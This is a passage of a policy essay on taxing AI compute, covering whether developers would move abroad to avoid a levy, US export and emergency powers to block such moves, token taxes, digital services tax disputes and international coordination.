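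In October 2026 the Finnish authorities ordered Google to stop preparing sites at Muhos and Kajaani because it had cleared more than 500 hectares of forest without finishing the required environmental assessments. Google apologised and said it would comply fully, according to the Hindustan Times' *Google project in Finland halted after 250,000 trees were cut*. The police have since opened a criminal inquiry, and the government is considering a law that would give data centers the lowest priority for electricity.

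Finland could soon be a better test of how companies respond to a levy. More than 96,000 people have signed a petition for tighter control of data centers, including a special levy, according to UA.News' *Finland’s regulator halts Google’s preparatory work for data centers*. Google will have cleared land and signed a power contract by the time parliament considers the petition, so leaving will be harder for the company than it was in 2025.

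### Would a compute tax push investment abroad?

Ostertag writes in an article for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation that a compute tax would not hinder global AI development but would simply direct investment and innovation elsewhere, which amounts to a claim of almost complete leakage.

Ostertag's evidence is that AI companies have begun looking for sites abroad because American policymakers are resisting data centers, with Brazil and Mexico as the newest hotspots. That resistance may well affect where companies build, but none of Ostertag's examples shows a company responding to a tax. Resistance can stop a project altogether, whereas a tax only makes it more expensive. Companies that go abroad to escape local opposition may also face it there, as Google has in Finland and Anthropic's landlord has in Queensland.

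Ostertag's compute tax could fall either on companies that operate data centers or on consumers who buy AI services. A tax on consumers would depend on where they are rather than where the model was trained, so it would give developers no reason to train abroad.

The Reason Foundation, which campaigns for free markets, also opposes a compute tax. Its piece *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* argues that the tax would reduce productivity and American competitiveness, but names no company that would move.

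*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) claims the opposite, that investment flows towards regulated markets. Abiri, a law professor, argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty, and draws largely on research about environmental regulation. Google's complaint about predictability in Finland fits that argument, though the AI projects described here do not prove it. Developers have invested in places with new rules and taxes, but they mostly say they chose them for the power and the customers.

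The evidence supports a weaker version of Ostertag's claim. Companies consider taxes when they choose sites, and a new tax can make them publicly hesitate. But no frontier developer is yet known to have moved its training, researchers or head office because of a tax, perhaps because governments have asked for so little so far.

The public record also omits many decisions, because developers seek attention when they threaten to leave but have no reason to announce that they have dropped a country from a shortlist. Governments often respond to such threats by changing the rule, as when Wiener removed criminal penalties and a planned new state agency from California's SB 1047. A developer's decision to stay after such a change doesn't show what it would have done under the original version.

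New data centers abroad don't necessarily mean fewer in the United States, because developers are short of computing capacity and may build in Finland as well as in Texas. To find out whether a levy had caused leakage, a researcher would need to know how much a developer would have built at home without the levy, which can't be determined from announcements of foreign projects.

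## Whether a government can stop a developer from leaving

A developer's threat to leave works only if the government would let the developer leave. An exit control is a legal power to stop or penalise the transfer of a company, its chips or its model weights abroad. The United States has applied such powers to advanced chips since 2022, and in June 2026 it applied them to two AI models.

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, makes the fullest case that these powers could keep developers in the country. It considers a developer that wants to escape American control completely. The developer would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property abroad, because the government could still restrict a company that rented computing from an American cloud provider.

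The US president can require a license to export chips, even when a company is shipping its own chips to its own building abroad. He can also declare an emergency and block transactions with foreigners, which could stop a developer from moving money or model weights out of the country. He can do both without a vote in Congress, and evading either restriction is a crime.

A developer could not leave secretly. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier developer would need to move millions. Hundreds or thousands of employees would know, and any bank, cloud company or shipping firm that helped would face penalties too.

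The developer could instead abandon its American assets and start again abroad. Redwood Research thinks the developer would then lose its competitive position unless it was already far ahead. Most of its chips are probably in the US, and the government could press chip makers not to sell it replacements. It would also lose American investors and every bank that wants to do business in the US. Its researchers could take what they remembered, but that probably wouldn't be enough to catch up.

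Redwood Research concludes that the government could stop a developer from leaving and probably would, so developers cannot gain leverage by threatening to relocate. Its point about secrecy is hard to dispute, but its legal claims are less certain.

### Chips

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls chip exports through the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations also cover advanced chips made abroad with American technology, so a developer could not avoid them by having a Taiwanese factory ship directly to a foreign site.

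However, the US government doesn't always use its power to require a license. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the rule exempted 18 allies and would have required companies with a global authorisation to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the US and certain allied countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Chips for China and most of the Middle East still need a license, but those for countries such as Finland and Canada generally don't.

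To stop a developer from moving to Canada, BIS would therefore have to create a new requirement. It can do this very quickly with an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly about chip exports to China. The letters are based on specific dangers, such as weapons of mass destruction or foreign military intelligence. A developer that moved to Canada to avoid a tax would not obviously pose either.

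### Model weights

Some readers of Redwood Research's essay objected that model weights are not under export control. The AI Diffusion Rule did add a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the government never enforced it and formally removed it in November 2026. No general license requirement for weights has replaced it.

The US government can impose a license requirement by letter. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and did not give details of the security concern. The company could not quickly sort users by nationality, so it switched both models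 off for everyone.

Two weeks later the department let some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. It then lifted the controls on both models, and access began to return on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The legal basis for the order was disputed. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists the letter's two grounds: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the risk that foreign military-intelligence services would get the models. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the second ground to restrict every foreigner in the world. BIS had also advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export.

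This last doubt matters less for a developer that wants to leave. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls, because they are the technology itself. A developer that moved abroad would have to copy its weights there, whereas a customer who sends questions to a model never receives them. The government's legal position is therefore stronger against a departing developer than against Anthropic's foreign customers.

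No court appears to have settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued in June, arguing that the order went beyond the government's powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The department lifted the controls about a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

Controls on weights could also drive away some of the people a government wants to keep. Rozenshtein warns that a lasting ban on access by foreign employees would make it very difficult for American developers to hire abroad. Researchers who could no longer work on their employer's best model would have a good reason to take a job in another country.

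### Emergency powers and the courts

The emergency law is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. The president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from outside the United States. He can then block dealings in any property in which a foreign country or one of its citizens has an interest.

Redwood Research expects the loss of control over frontier AI to count as such a threat. This is the least certain of its legal claims, because an American company's own decision would cause the loss. The foreign-interest requirement would be easier to meet, since a developer can hardly move abroad without a foreign landlord, lender or buyer.

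Model weights raise another difficulty because IEEPA exempts "information or informational materials". In 2020, federal judges relied partly on that exemption to block restrictions on TikTok. A developer could argue that weights are information too, but the exemption does not cover some material that export law controls separately.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the US Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that IEEPA does not allow the president to impose tariffs. The majority contrasted taxing with the powers the act lists, such as the power to "prevent or prohibit" exports. As Redwood Research points out, the ruling therefore leaves intact the power to block a departure. But three of the six justices in the majority wanted clear authorisation from Congress before a president takes such a far-reaching step, even in an emergency. If the president stopped a developer from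 emigrating, it could argue that this also requires clear authorisation.

The Constitution also forbids even Congress from taxing exports. The government may be able to prohibit a shipment of chips to Canada, but it could not charge a fee based on the chips' value for allowing it.

A federal district court in California has already overturned one set of national-security measures against a developer. In February and March 2026 the government named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defense contractors from doing business with it. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the court called the government's evidence "slim". The judge described the measures as illegal and baseless (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). A narrower case was still pending in Washington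 at the time.

That ruling came six months after the first measures, though the judge had temporarily blocked some of them earlier. A developer that tried to leave might also win eventually, but it could lose a lot before then. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $1.3 billion a week. If frozen accounts kept it from taking payments for one week, the delayed payments would be almost six times the $220 million that the charges in the earlier example would cost in a year.

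### What the government did in November 2026

On 16 November BIS released a rule against another kind of evasion, in which Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad instead of importing them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a license if it knows the chips are going to a data center that gives companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo more than a set amount of computing power. That amount equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

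The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. An American developer that buys chips for a site in Malaysia can therefore train there without a license, but it would need one if it moved its head office to Singapore. It is less clear whether a license is needed when a Malaysian landlord buys the chips and an American developer rents them.

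Four days later President Trump threatened to put "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad. He mentioned a project in Finland and admitted he had not yet told his officials about the idea, according to *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026).

| Measure | Status | Effect on an American developer |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses for data centers that rent many chips to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November 2026; comments open until 19 January 2027 | Little, unless its foreign landlord has such customers |
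| Licenses for chips sent to five more countries | In force under the same rule | Exempt with monthly reports while its headquarters are in the US |
| General control on model weights | Removed by the same rule | No license needed unless the government orders one |
| June order on Anthropic's models | Lifted | None now, but the government could send a similar letter |
| Tax on American data centers abroad | Only announced, without a rate or date | None yet |

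Companies that already rent large amounts of computing to Chinese customers have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), a law firm's summary dated 3 December, still describes the rule as interim.

The rule could face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to say that providing computing power was outside its authority. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by late November, and the bill will lapse when this Congress ends.

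Trump cannot impose the tax by himself. IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026) notes that only Congress can create a federal tax, though it can delegate specific powers, and that Trump named no law that would let him act. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January, so he would need their votes. He also spoke of banning the projects, which might fit export or emergency law better than a tax does but would also need a legal basis. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) reports that neither idea was settled policy as of 22 November.

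Even a small tax of this kind could cancel the benefit of training abroad to avoid a levy. A one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion, so an annual tax of 0.6% of that cost would be about $220 million, as much as the charges on four large training runs. But the tax would also fall on foreign sites that American companies build to serve local customers, even if the companies did no training there.

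### Which objections survive

Another objection to Redwood Research's argument is that a developer can move its legal seat abroad and keep renting data centers in the United States. The objection is sound for a charge on companies registered in the US, which the developer could avoid by moving. The developer would still be subject to American control, however, and the move would carry a risk, because IEEPA applies more easily to a foreign company's property than to an American one's.

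Critics also argue that a developer could leave gradually. Chips wear out in a few years, so the location of today's clusters will soon matter less than the location of the next ones. Redwood Research expects even a slow departure to provoke the government. So far, though, American developers have been able to plan large sites in Finland, Canada and Australia, and the new rule exempts them in five other countries. Trump's threat is the first sign that this could change. The objection therefore holds under current policy, although the government could restrict later shipments of chips.

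The hardest objection to answer is that a president friendly to the developers might let them leave. The Trump administration has allowed some chip sales to China and supported data centers in the Middle East. Redwood Research replies that chip exports earn money for American companies and spread American technology, while a developer's departure would do neither. The June order and the November threat make it more plausible that this administration would try to stop a developer from leaving. But they also show how hard its actions are to predict, since it lifted the order within three weeks and announced the tax before consulting anyone.

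The answer could also depend on why a developer is leaving. Congress would have to pass any federal levy, but the president would decide whether to block an exit. A president who had opposed the levy might be less willing to punish a company for avoiding it.

Individual researchers can still leave. Foreign companies already hire staff from American developers, and Redwood Research accepts that people could go abroad with their own money. It doubts only that they could take enough chips, capital and intellectual property to compete.

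### Britain, the EU and Canada

Other governments have some of the same legal tools. Britain and Canada both require permits to export certain sensitive goods and technology, and both can block foreign takeovers on security grounds. Britain's National Security and Investment Act also covers purchases of assets such as intellectual property. These takeover laws would help if a foreign company tried to buy a British or Canadian developer, but they are less suited to stopping a developer from moving its own staff and training abroad.

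The EU has common rules on exporting technology with military uses, but national authorities issue the licenses. A member state can do little to stop a company from moving elsewhere in the EU, because EU law protects the freedom to set up business in another member state.

None of these governments appears to have used its powers to stop an AI developer from leaving, and none has as much leverage as the United States. Google DeepMind has its head office in London, but its main data centers are in the United States, and the British government would find it hard to stop Google from training its next model there. American export rules can also restrict shipments of advanced chips from Britain to third countries.

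Britain, the EU or Canada would therefore have to keep a charge low enough, or be attractive enough in other ways, that developers chose to stay.

### What this means for a charge

An exit control can deter a developer even if the government might not use it. Suppose, as before, that leaving would save a developer $2.2 billion in today's money and that moving would cost $1 billion. If the move succeeded, the developer would gain $1.2 billion. If the government blocked the move after the developer had spent the $1 billion, and fines and frozen accounts cost another $5 billion, the developer would lose $6 billion. The attempt would therefore lose money on average if the chance of being blocked were above one in six.

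The control would also strengthen the government's position in negotiations. In the earlier bargaining example, a developer that gained $400 million a year from staying agreed to a charge of $150 million. If it could not leave, its only alternative would be to stop frontier training. Suppose that training is worth $2 billion a year to the developer, and the country still gains $100 million a year from its presence. Equal bargaining would then produce a charge of $950 million. A government that charged this much might keep its existing developers, but new ones would have a strong reason to start elsewhere.

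A developer can put its next training cluster abroad much more easily than it can move the whole company. An American developer could still build in Finland or Canada and avoid a US levy on domestic training runs without breaking any current export rule. Congress could respond by charging every developer headquartered in the United States for its large training runs worldwide. Building abroad would then no longer avoid the levy, and a developer that tried to move its headquarters would face the exit controls. Foreign rivals would still not pay the levy, which would put American developers at a disadvantage.

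A US state that introduces its own charge cannot rely on exit controls, because export and emergency law apply to transfers abroad. California, for example, could not use them to stop OpenAI from moving to Texas. Its nearest substitute is OpenAI's qualified promise to the attorney general to keep its headquarters in the state. Virginia and Alberta have even less control over where a company does its next training run.

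## Market-based charges and foreign retaliation

Most governments cannot stop a developer from training models abroad, but they can use a market-based charge to collect money on every model it sells in their territory.

Suppose Country A introduces the charges from the earlier example, which cost a developer $220 million a year for four large runs. Country B charges nothing, and the developer has customers in both countries.

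| Charge in Country A | Owed if it trains in A | Owed if it trains in B | Saved by training in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place-based | $220 million | $0 | $220 million |
| Market-based, models sold in A | $220 million | $220 million | $0 |
| Market-based, models not sold in A | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The developer might still train in B because power is cheaper there, but the charge would no longer be a reason to.

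The developer could still avoid the charge by leaving A's market, much as Meta kept some models out of the EU. If customers in A bring it $2 billion a year in profit, it would lose far more by leaving than by paying the charge. But it would be $70 million better off leaving if they bring in only $150 million. A small country therefore has much less power to impose such a charge than a large one.

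A small country could charge only for its share of the developer's sales. If A accounted for 5% of sales, the bill would be $11 million. Dividing the levy this way would also prevent the same run from being charged in full many times if other countries copied the idea. If ten countries each charged the full $50 million levy, the developer would owe $500 million, as much as the run's compute cost. Testing is harder to divide because a thorough test costs about the same however few people use the model, so a small country would do better to accept another country's results.

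Governments can realistically collect market-based charges from foreign companies. The EU already collects value-added tax (VAT) on digital services that foreign companies sell to European consumers, and a company outside the EU can file one return for all member states. But this approach requires a sale, and there may be none to charge if a foreign developer lets people download its model for free.

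### Taxing tokens

*Position*, by three researchers at Oxford, proposes a token tax, the most detailed design for a market-based AI tax. Companies would pay a percentage of what they bill for tokens to the country where the user is. At a 10% rate, a company that billed a customer in Greece $1 would owe Greece 10 cents. Only companies above a revenue threshold would pay, and sales to other businesses would be exempt.

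Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 ran at about $67 billion a year, so a token tax of 0.33% on all of them would raise about $220 million a year. If business customers were exempt and accounted for four fifths of sales (an invented share), the rate on the remaining sales would have to be about 1.6% to raise the same amount. VAT can spare businesses without losing revenue because it taxes what they eventually sell to consumers, whereas a token tax has no later stage at which to collect.

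The cloud company that runs the model would check the developer's figures in up to three stages. It would first compare the reported token count with its own logs. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate based on average use for that type of model, much as Norway has used standard prices to tax oil. As a last resort, auditors would get access to the model's internals. *Position* concedes that nobody has yet solved the first two stages, so a tax introduced now would need the third, which developers would resist because it could expose trade secrets.

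A developer could cheat on the tax by splitting the same text into a different number of tokens, secretly answering with a cheaper model, or misreporting the hidden tokens that a model produces while it reasons. A customer could also avoid the tax by running a free model on its own chips. The proposed remedy for such avoidance is an international register of advanced chips, which would be harder to set up than the tax.

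The idea of using cloud companies as inspectors comes from earlier work on training rules. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) concluded that these companies can probably tell training from everyday use and measure the compute involved, mostly with data they already have. Without seeing a developer's code, they cannot confirm which data it trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. Their logs would therefore be better evidence for a compute levy than for a testing duty.

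Much of this auditing may be unnecessary. If the tax is a percentage of the bill, a tax office needs to know what customers paid, not how many tokens they received. Using a percentage also weakens the earlier objection that a FLOP tax falls as models become more efficient, because a percentage tax on tokens does too. If efficiency halves the price of a token, the tax on it also halves.

Free services would escape the charge altogether because their users get no bill. One example is a search engine that answers questions with AI and earns its money from advertising. Faivre and Cen raise a related problem with electricity taxes, which is whether the electricity used for ordinary search results counts as AI use.

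### Canada gave up its digital tax and France did not

Digital services taxes are the closest precedent for a market-based AI charge. They apply to the revenue that large online companies earn from users in a country, even if the companies have no offices there. Roughly half of the OECD's European members have proposed, announced or introduced one, according to the Tax Foundation, cited in WCBI's *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax* (2026). Most of the companies that pay are American.

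Canada enacted its digital services tax in June 2024. The tax was 3% of Canadian digital revenue above C$20 million a year, for groups with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million, and it applied retroactively from January 2022. The first payment, covering several years, was due on 30 June 2025. American business groups expected their members to owe about $2 billion.

On 27 June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over the tax. Two days later, the night before the payment was due, the Canadian government said it would withdraw the tax. The talks resumed, and the government later put the repeal in its budget legislation. But the United States still raised its tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35% on 1 August, and in October Trump ended the talks again, this time over a television advertisement.

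France has kept its digital services tax since 2019. The tax takes 3% of revenue from certain digital services and applies to companies with more than €25 million of such revenue in France and €750 million worldwide (Jacobs, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs on any country imposing digital services taxes*). French lawmakers have proposed doubling the rate to 6%. In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French wine and champagne unless France dropped the tax, and President Emmanuel Macron said France would not give in.

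The main difference between Canada and France is probably how much trade they had to lose. About three quarters of Canada's goods exports go to the United States, compared with less than a tenth of France's. France also negotiates trade as part of the EU, which can retaliate on behalf of all its members. A large payment under Canada's tax was due on a fixed date, which gave the United States an obvious moment to apply pressure. Britain also kept its 2% digital services tax when it reached a trade deal with the United States in May 2025.

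The large platforms stayed in all three countries and passed on some of the cost. Amazon raised its fees for French sellers, and Google added a 2.5% surcharge to advertisements shown in Canada. If a country charged developers for selling AI models, its own residents could likewise pay much of the charge.

### American threats in 2026

The United States has since extended its threats to every country that has a digital services tax, and to the EU over its rules for large online platforms.

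| Date in 2026 | American action | Outcome by late November |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Trump threatens a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax | No such tariff appears to have followed |
| 21 July | Members of Congress ask for a trade investigation of two EU digital laws | Trump announced one against the EU three days later |
| 24 July | Trump announces an investigation of the EU over fines on American technology companies | No published finding appears to have followed |
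| 25 November | The US Trade Representative proposes tariffs on 14 economies, including the EU, over manufacturing | Public comments open until 5 January 2027 |

Trump wrote that the June tariff would take effect immediately and "supersede Trade Deals" (Turan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs on countries imposing digital services taxes*). EU countries had approved a deal the day before that capped American tariffs on most of their goods at 15%. A European Commission spokesman promised a swift and decisive response (ARY News, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariff on EU countries over digital services tax*).

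*US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of Congress complained about the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms can use their market power, and the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal and harmful content. On 23 July the European Commission fined Google's parent company €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. The fine comprised €460 million for favouring Google's own services in search results and €430 million for its app-store rules, according to The News International's *Trump orders EU trade probe over $1B Google fine* (2026). CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) reports that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said the fines would be reversed.

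These threats were about taxes and platform rules, not the AI Act's testing duties. But in December 2025 the US Trade Representative had also threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies in response to EU digital rules, and named the French AI developer Mistral among them.

The president cannot easily impose a 100% tariff overnight. The Supreme Court ruling described earlier bars him from using emergency powers for tariffs, so his administration has turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. That law requires the Trade Representative to first investigate and find that a foreign practice is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American trade. Mondaq's *Trade Policy Plan B* (2026) notes that an investigation can take up to a year, but that the law sets no limit on the resulting tariff and requires a review only after four years.

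The US Trade Representative's November findings (USTR, 2026) were about factories producing more than the market needs. They would lead to a tariff of up to 15% on European goods, or 20% if the United States is dissatisfied with the EU's commitments, according to *Tariff-ied!* (The National Law Review, 2026). Those rates suggest that the 100% tariff threatened in June was not in force. The United States could still use the five-point difference as a bargaining tool in other disputes.

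Suppose a country exports $40 billion of goods a year to the United States and an AI charge would earn it $100 million. A 1% US tariff on those goods would come to $400 million. American importers would bear some of that, but the country's exporters could easily lose more than its treasury gained, and they would quickly complain to the finance minister. The threat of a tariff alone can be enough to stop the charge.

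A European compute levy would be an easy target for retaliation because it would fall almost entirely on foreign companies, even if its wording were neutral. Its threshold would cover only the largest training runs, and nearly all the developers that carry them out are American or Chinese. VAT has also attracted American complaints, but it is easier to defend because domestic companies pay it on the same terms.

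*Position* suggests that a coalition could resist this pressure, and points out that the EU passed its data-protection law and the AI Act despite American opposition. But taxes are harder for the EU to pass than regulation, because every member state must agree to them. The European Commission proposed an EU-wide digital services tax in 2018, but a few member states blocked it.

The United States would be at less risk from foreign retaliation if it imposed a market-based charge, because most of the companies paying it would be American and few countries could retaliate on the same scale.

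### Would a charge hand the lead to China?

A common objection to any charge is that it would help a rival country overtake the one that imposed it. For the United States, the rival is China. The objection combines two claims, that developers would move to the rival and that those who stayed would fall behind.

The first claim is weak when the rival is China. An American developer that moved there would lose access to the most advanced chips and face the exit controls described earlier. It would also come under Chinese rules. Abiri notes that China has required security assessments of public AI services since 2023, and that one such assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by roughly six months.

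Relocation to a third country is more plausible. Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that American developers "may be forced to relocate overseas" if they could not get enough energy, and that authoritarian governments were already courting them. But a market-based charge would give developers no reason to relocate.

The second claim is stronger, because a charge can slow a developer that never moves. A developer with a fixed budget that paid a 10% levy could buy about 9% less compute for its next training run. If the compute in the largest runs grows fourfold a year, that would put the developer about 25 days behind where it would otherwise have been. If it instead kept the run the same size and spread the cost over all its compute spending, the $220 million in charges would set it back less than two days at Anthropic's spending rate of nearly $40 billion a year.

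The 25-day delay would not grow from year to year as long as the levy stayed at 10% of the compute bill. A 21-day test could delay each release by up to three weeks. These delays could still compound if developers used each model to build the next one faster, because a late model would then delay all the later ones.

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the argument for dropping safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He rejects the three assumptions he says it depends on: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers down a lot, and that getting ahead without them makes a country safer.

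Abiri cites figures from Stanford University's AI Index. On a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and almost twelve times as much private investment. Abiri attributes this to falling computing costs, openly published models and researchers changing jobs.

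The figures are too old to show how large the gap is now. He also cites a general-knowledge test on which the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3, but scores on such a test bunch together once the best models answer most of it correctly, even if one is much better at harder work.

A short lead is also a reason to avoid delay. If the United States were only three months ahead, a 25-day delay would use up more than a quarter of its lead. Whether that matters depends on what a country can do with a three-month lead. Abiri accepts that giving up safety might be rational if even a year's superiority brought decisive benefits, such as a breakthrough in defense. But he thinks the rival would more likely acquire the same dangerous capabilities a few months later, when both countries would have weaker safeguards.

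His evidence on delay is mixed. Baidu's six months suggests that testing can be slow, yet he writes that most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once companies knew what paperwork to file. He cites a British scheme in which financial companies tried out new products under supervision and got approval 40% faster than usual, but joining was voluntary, so the scheme is weak evidence about compulsory testing. He concedes that badly designed rules do harm, citing American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, which he says cost banks more than $50 billion a year and hurt small banks most.

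The form of the charge also affects competition between American and Chinese developers. If the United States charged the full levy on any model sold there, an American developer would pay it on every training run, while a Chinese developer that avoided the American market would pay nothing and could undercut its rival in Brazil or India. If the levy covered only the American share of sales, neither would owe the United States anything on its sales in Brazil. A levy based on where a model is developed would be worse for American developers than either of these, because Chinese developers could sell in the United States without paying it.

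### Coordinating a charge

If several governments introduced the same charge together, developers would have fewer places to move to and retaliation would be harder. Heim and colleagues argue that even their plan for cloud companies to keep records needs many countries to join, or AI work will move to countries with less oversight.

The most ambitious attempt at this kind of coordination is the global minimum corporate tax, which more than 130 countries agreed on in 2021. It sets a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of groups with revenue of at least €750 million. If such a group earns $1 billion in a country that taxes it at 5%, it owes another $100 million. That country can collect this first. If it does not, the parent company's home country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can share it.

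A country therefore gains little by staying out, since another government will collect the tax it leaves uncollected. Many former low-tax locations decided to collect the tax themselves. Ireland, whose rate was 12.5%, now collects 15% from large groups. So does the United Arab Emirates, which used to have no general corporate tax.

But the United States obtained an exemption. In 2025 Congress was considering a tax on investors from countries whose taxes it judged unfair. In June the other G7 countries agreed to spare American groups from the top-up taxes that parent countries and third countries collect, and Congress dropped its proposal. The wider group of nearly 150 countries accepted the exemption in January 2026. American companies still owe top-up taxes in the countries where they earn their profits.

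The minimum tax does not cover compute, and an unprofitable developer may owe nothing under it. It also lets countries compete for data centers, because it exempts profit equal to a percentage of the value of equipment and buildings, eventually 5%. At that rate, a new $38 billion site could exempt up to $1.9 billion of profit a year.

The minimum tax's method would still suit a levy. If countries agreed on a minimum of $50 million per large run and one charged only $20 million, the countries where the developer sold the model could collect the other $30 million, divided according to sales. The developer would gain nothing by training in the cheaper country, and that country would have a reason to raise its own levy. But the main developers outside China are all American or have an American parent, so an exemption like the one in the minimum tax would leave almost nobody to pay.

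The EU's carbon border charge is another model. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement and a few other products have owed a charge for the emissions from making those goods, less any carbon price the producer has paid abroad. The EU collected emissions reports for more than two years before it charged anyone, and it uses standard estimates when a foreign producer supplies no data.

A compute levy could copy all of this. A government could start by requiring reports, estimate the FLOP used by any developer that refused to provide them, and deduct any levy paid elsewhere. But while emissions can be assigned to each tonne of imported steel, a developer trains a model once and can then sell it millions of times over a network, so governments would have to agree on how to divide one training run among many markets. European steelmakers also pay for carbon under the EU's own trading system,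 which helps the EU argue that it treats foreign producers equally. That argument would be harder to make for a compute levy because Europe has few frontier developers.

Neither model would bring in China, which could refuse to join or quietly refuse to comply. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to study when two rival states would both pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. Their preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a pause.

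A simplified version of their model illustrates the reasoning. Winning the race safely is worth 1, losing it is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states. As in the original model, a state that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, while one that pauses has none. In this version, the states are equally capable, and one that races against a paused rival has an 80% chance of winning, a figure invented for this example.

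| One state's average payoff | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.5 | 0.2 − 0.12C |
| It races | 0.68 − 0.12C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

Whatever the other state does, each state does better by racing if C is below 1.5 and by pausing if C is above 7.5. Between those values, each would pause if it were sure the other would, and race otherwise. Roussel and colleagues call this middle case a world of trust. They argue that fear of losing control of AI is growing, which would raise C, but they rely partly on opinion polls and researchers' statements, and governments may see the danger differently.

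A common charge would restrict countries much less than a pause, so a government would risk less if it joined and others cheated. A charge would also reduce the danger much less, and in one respect it is harder to verify. Inspectors can check whether a country has stopped its largest runs by looking for busy data centers, but a country that agrees to charge for those runs can collect the levy in public and return the money to developers through subsidies, cheap loans or government contracts. China supports its technology companies in all of these ways, and the United States subsidises chip factories.

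The American and Chinese governments held talks on AI in 2026, but a charge on training does not appear to have been on the agenda. The talks could still build some of the trust that the middle case requires. Most proposals to limit the speed of AI development directly would require someone to count large training runs and check what developers report. Governments that agreed to do that would have most of the information they needed for a common levy, though they would still have to agree on how to handle subsidies.
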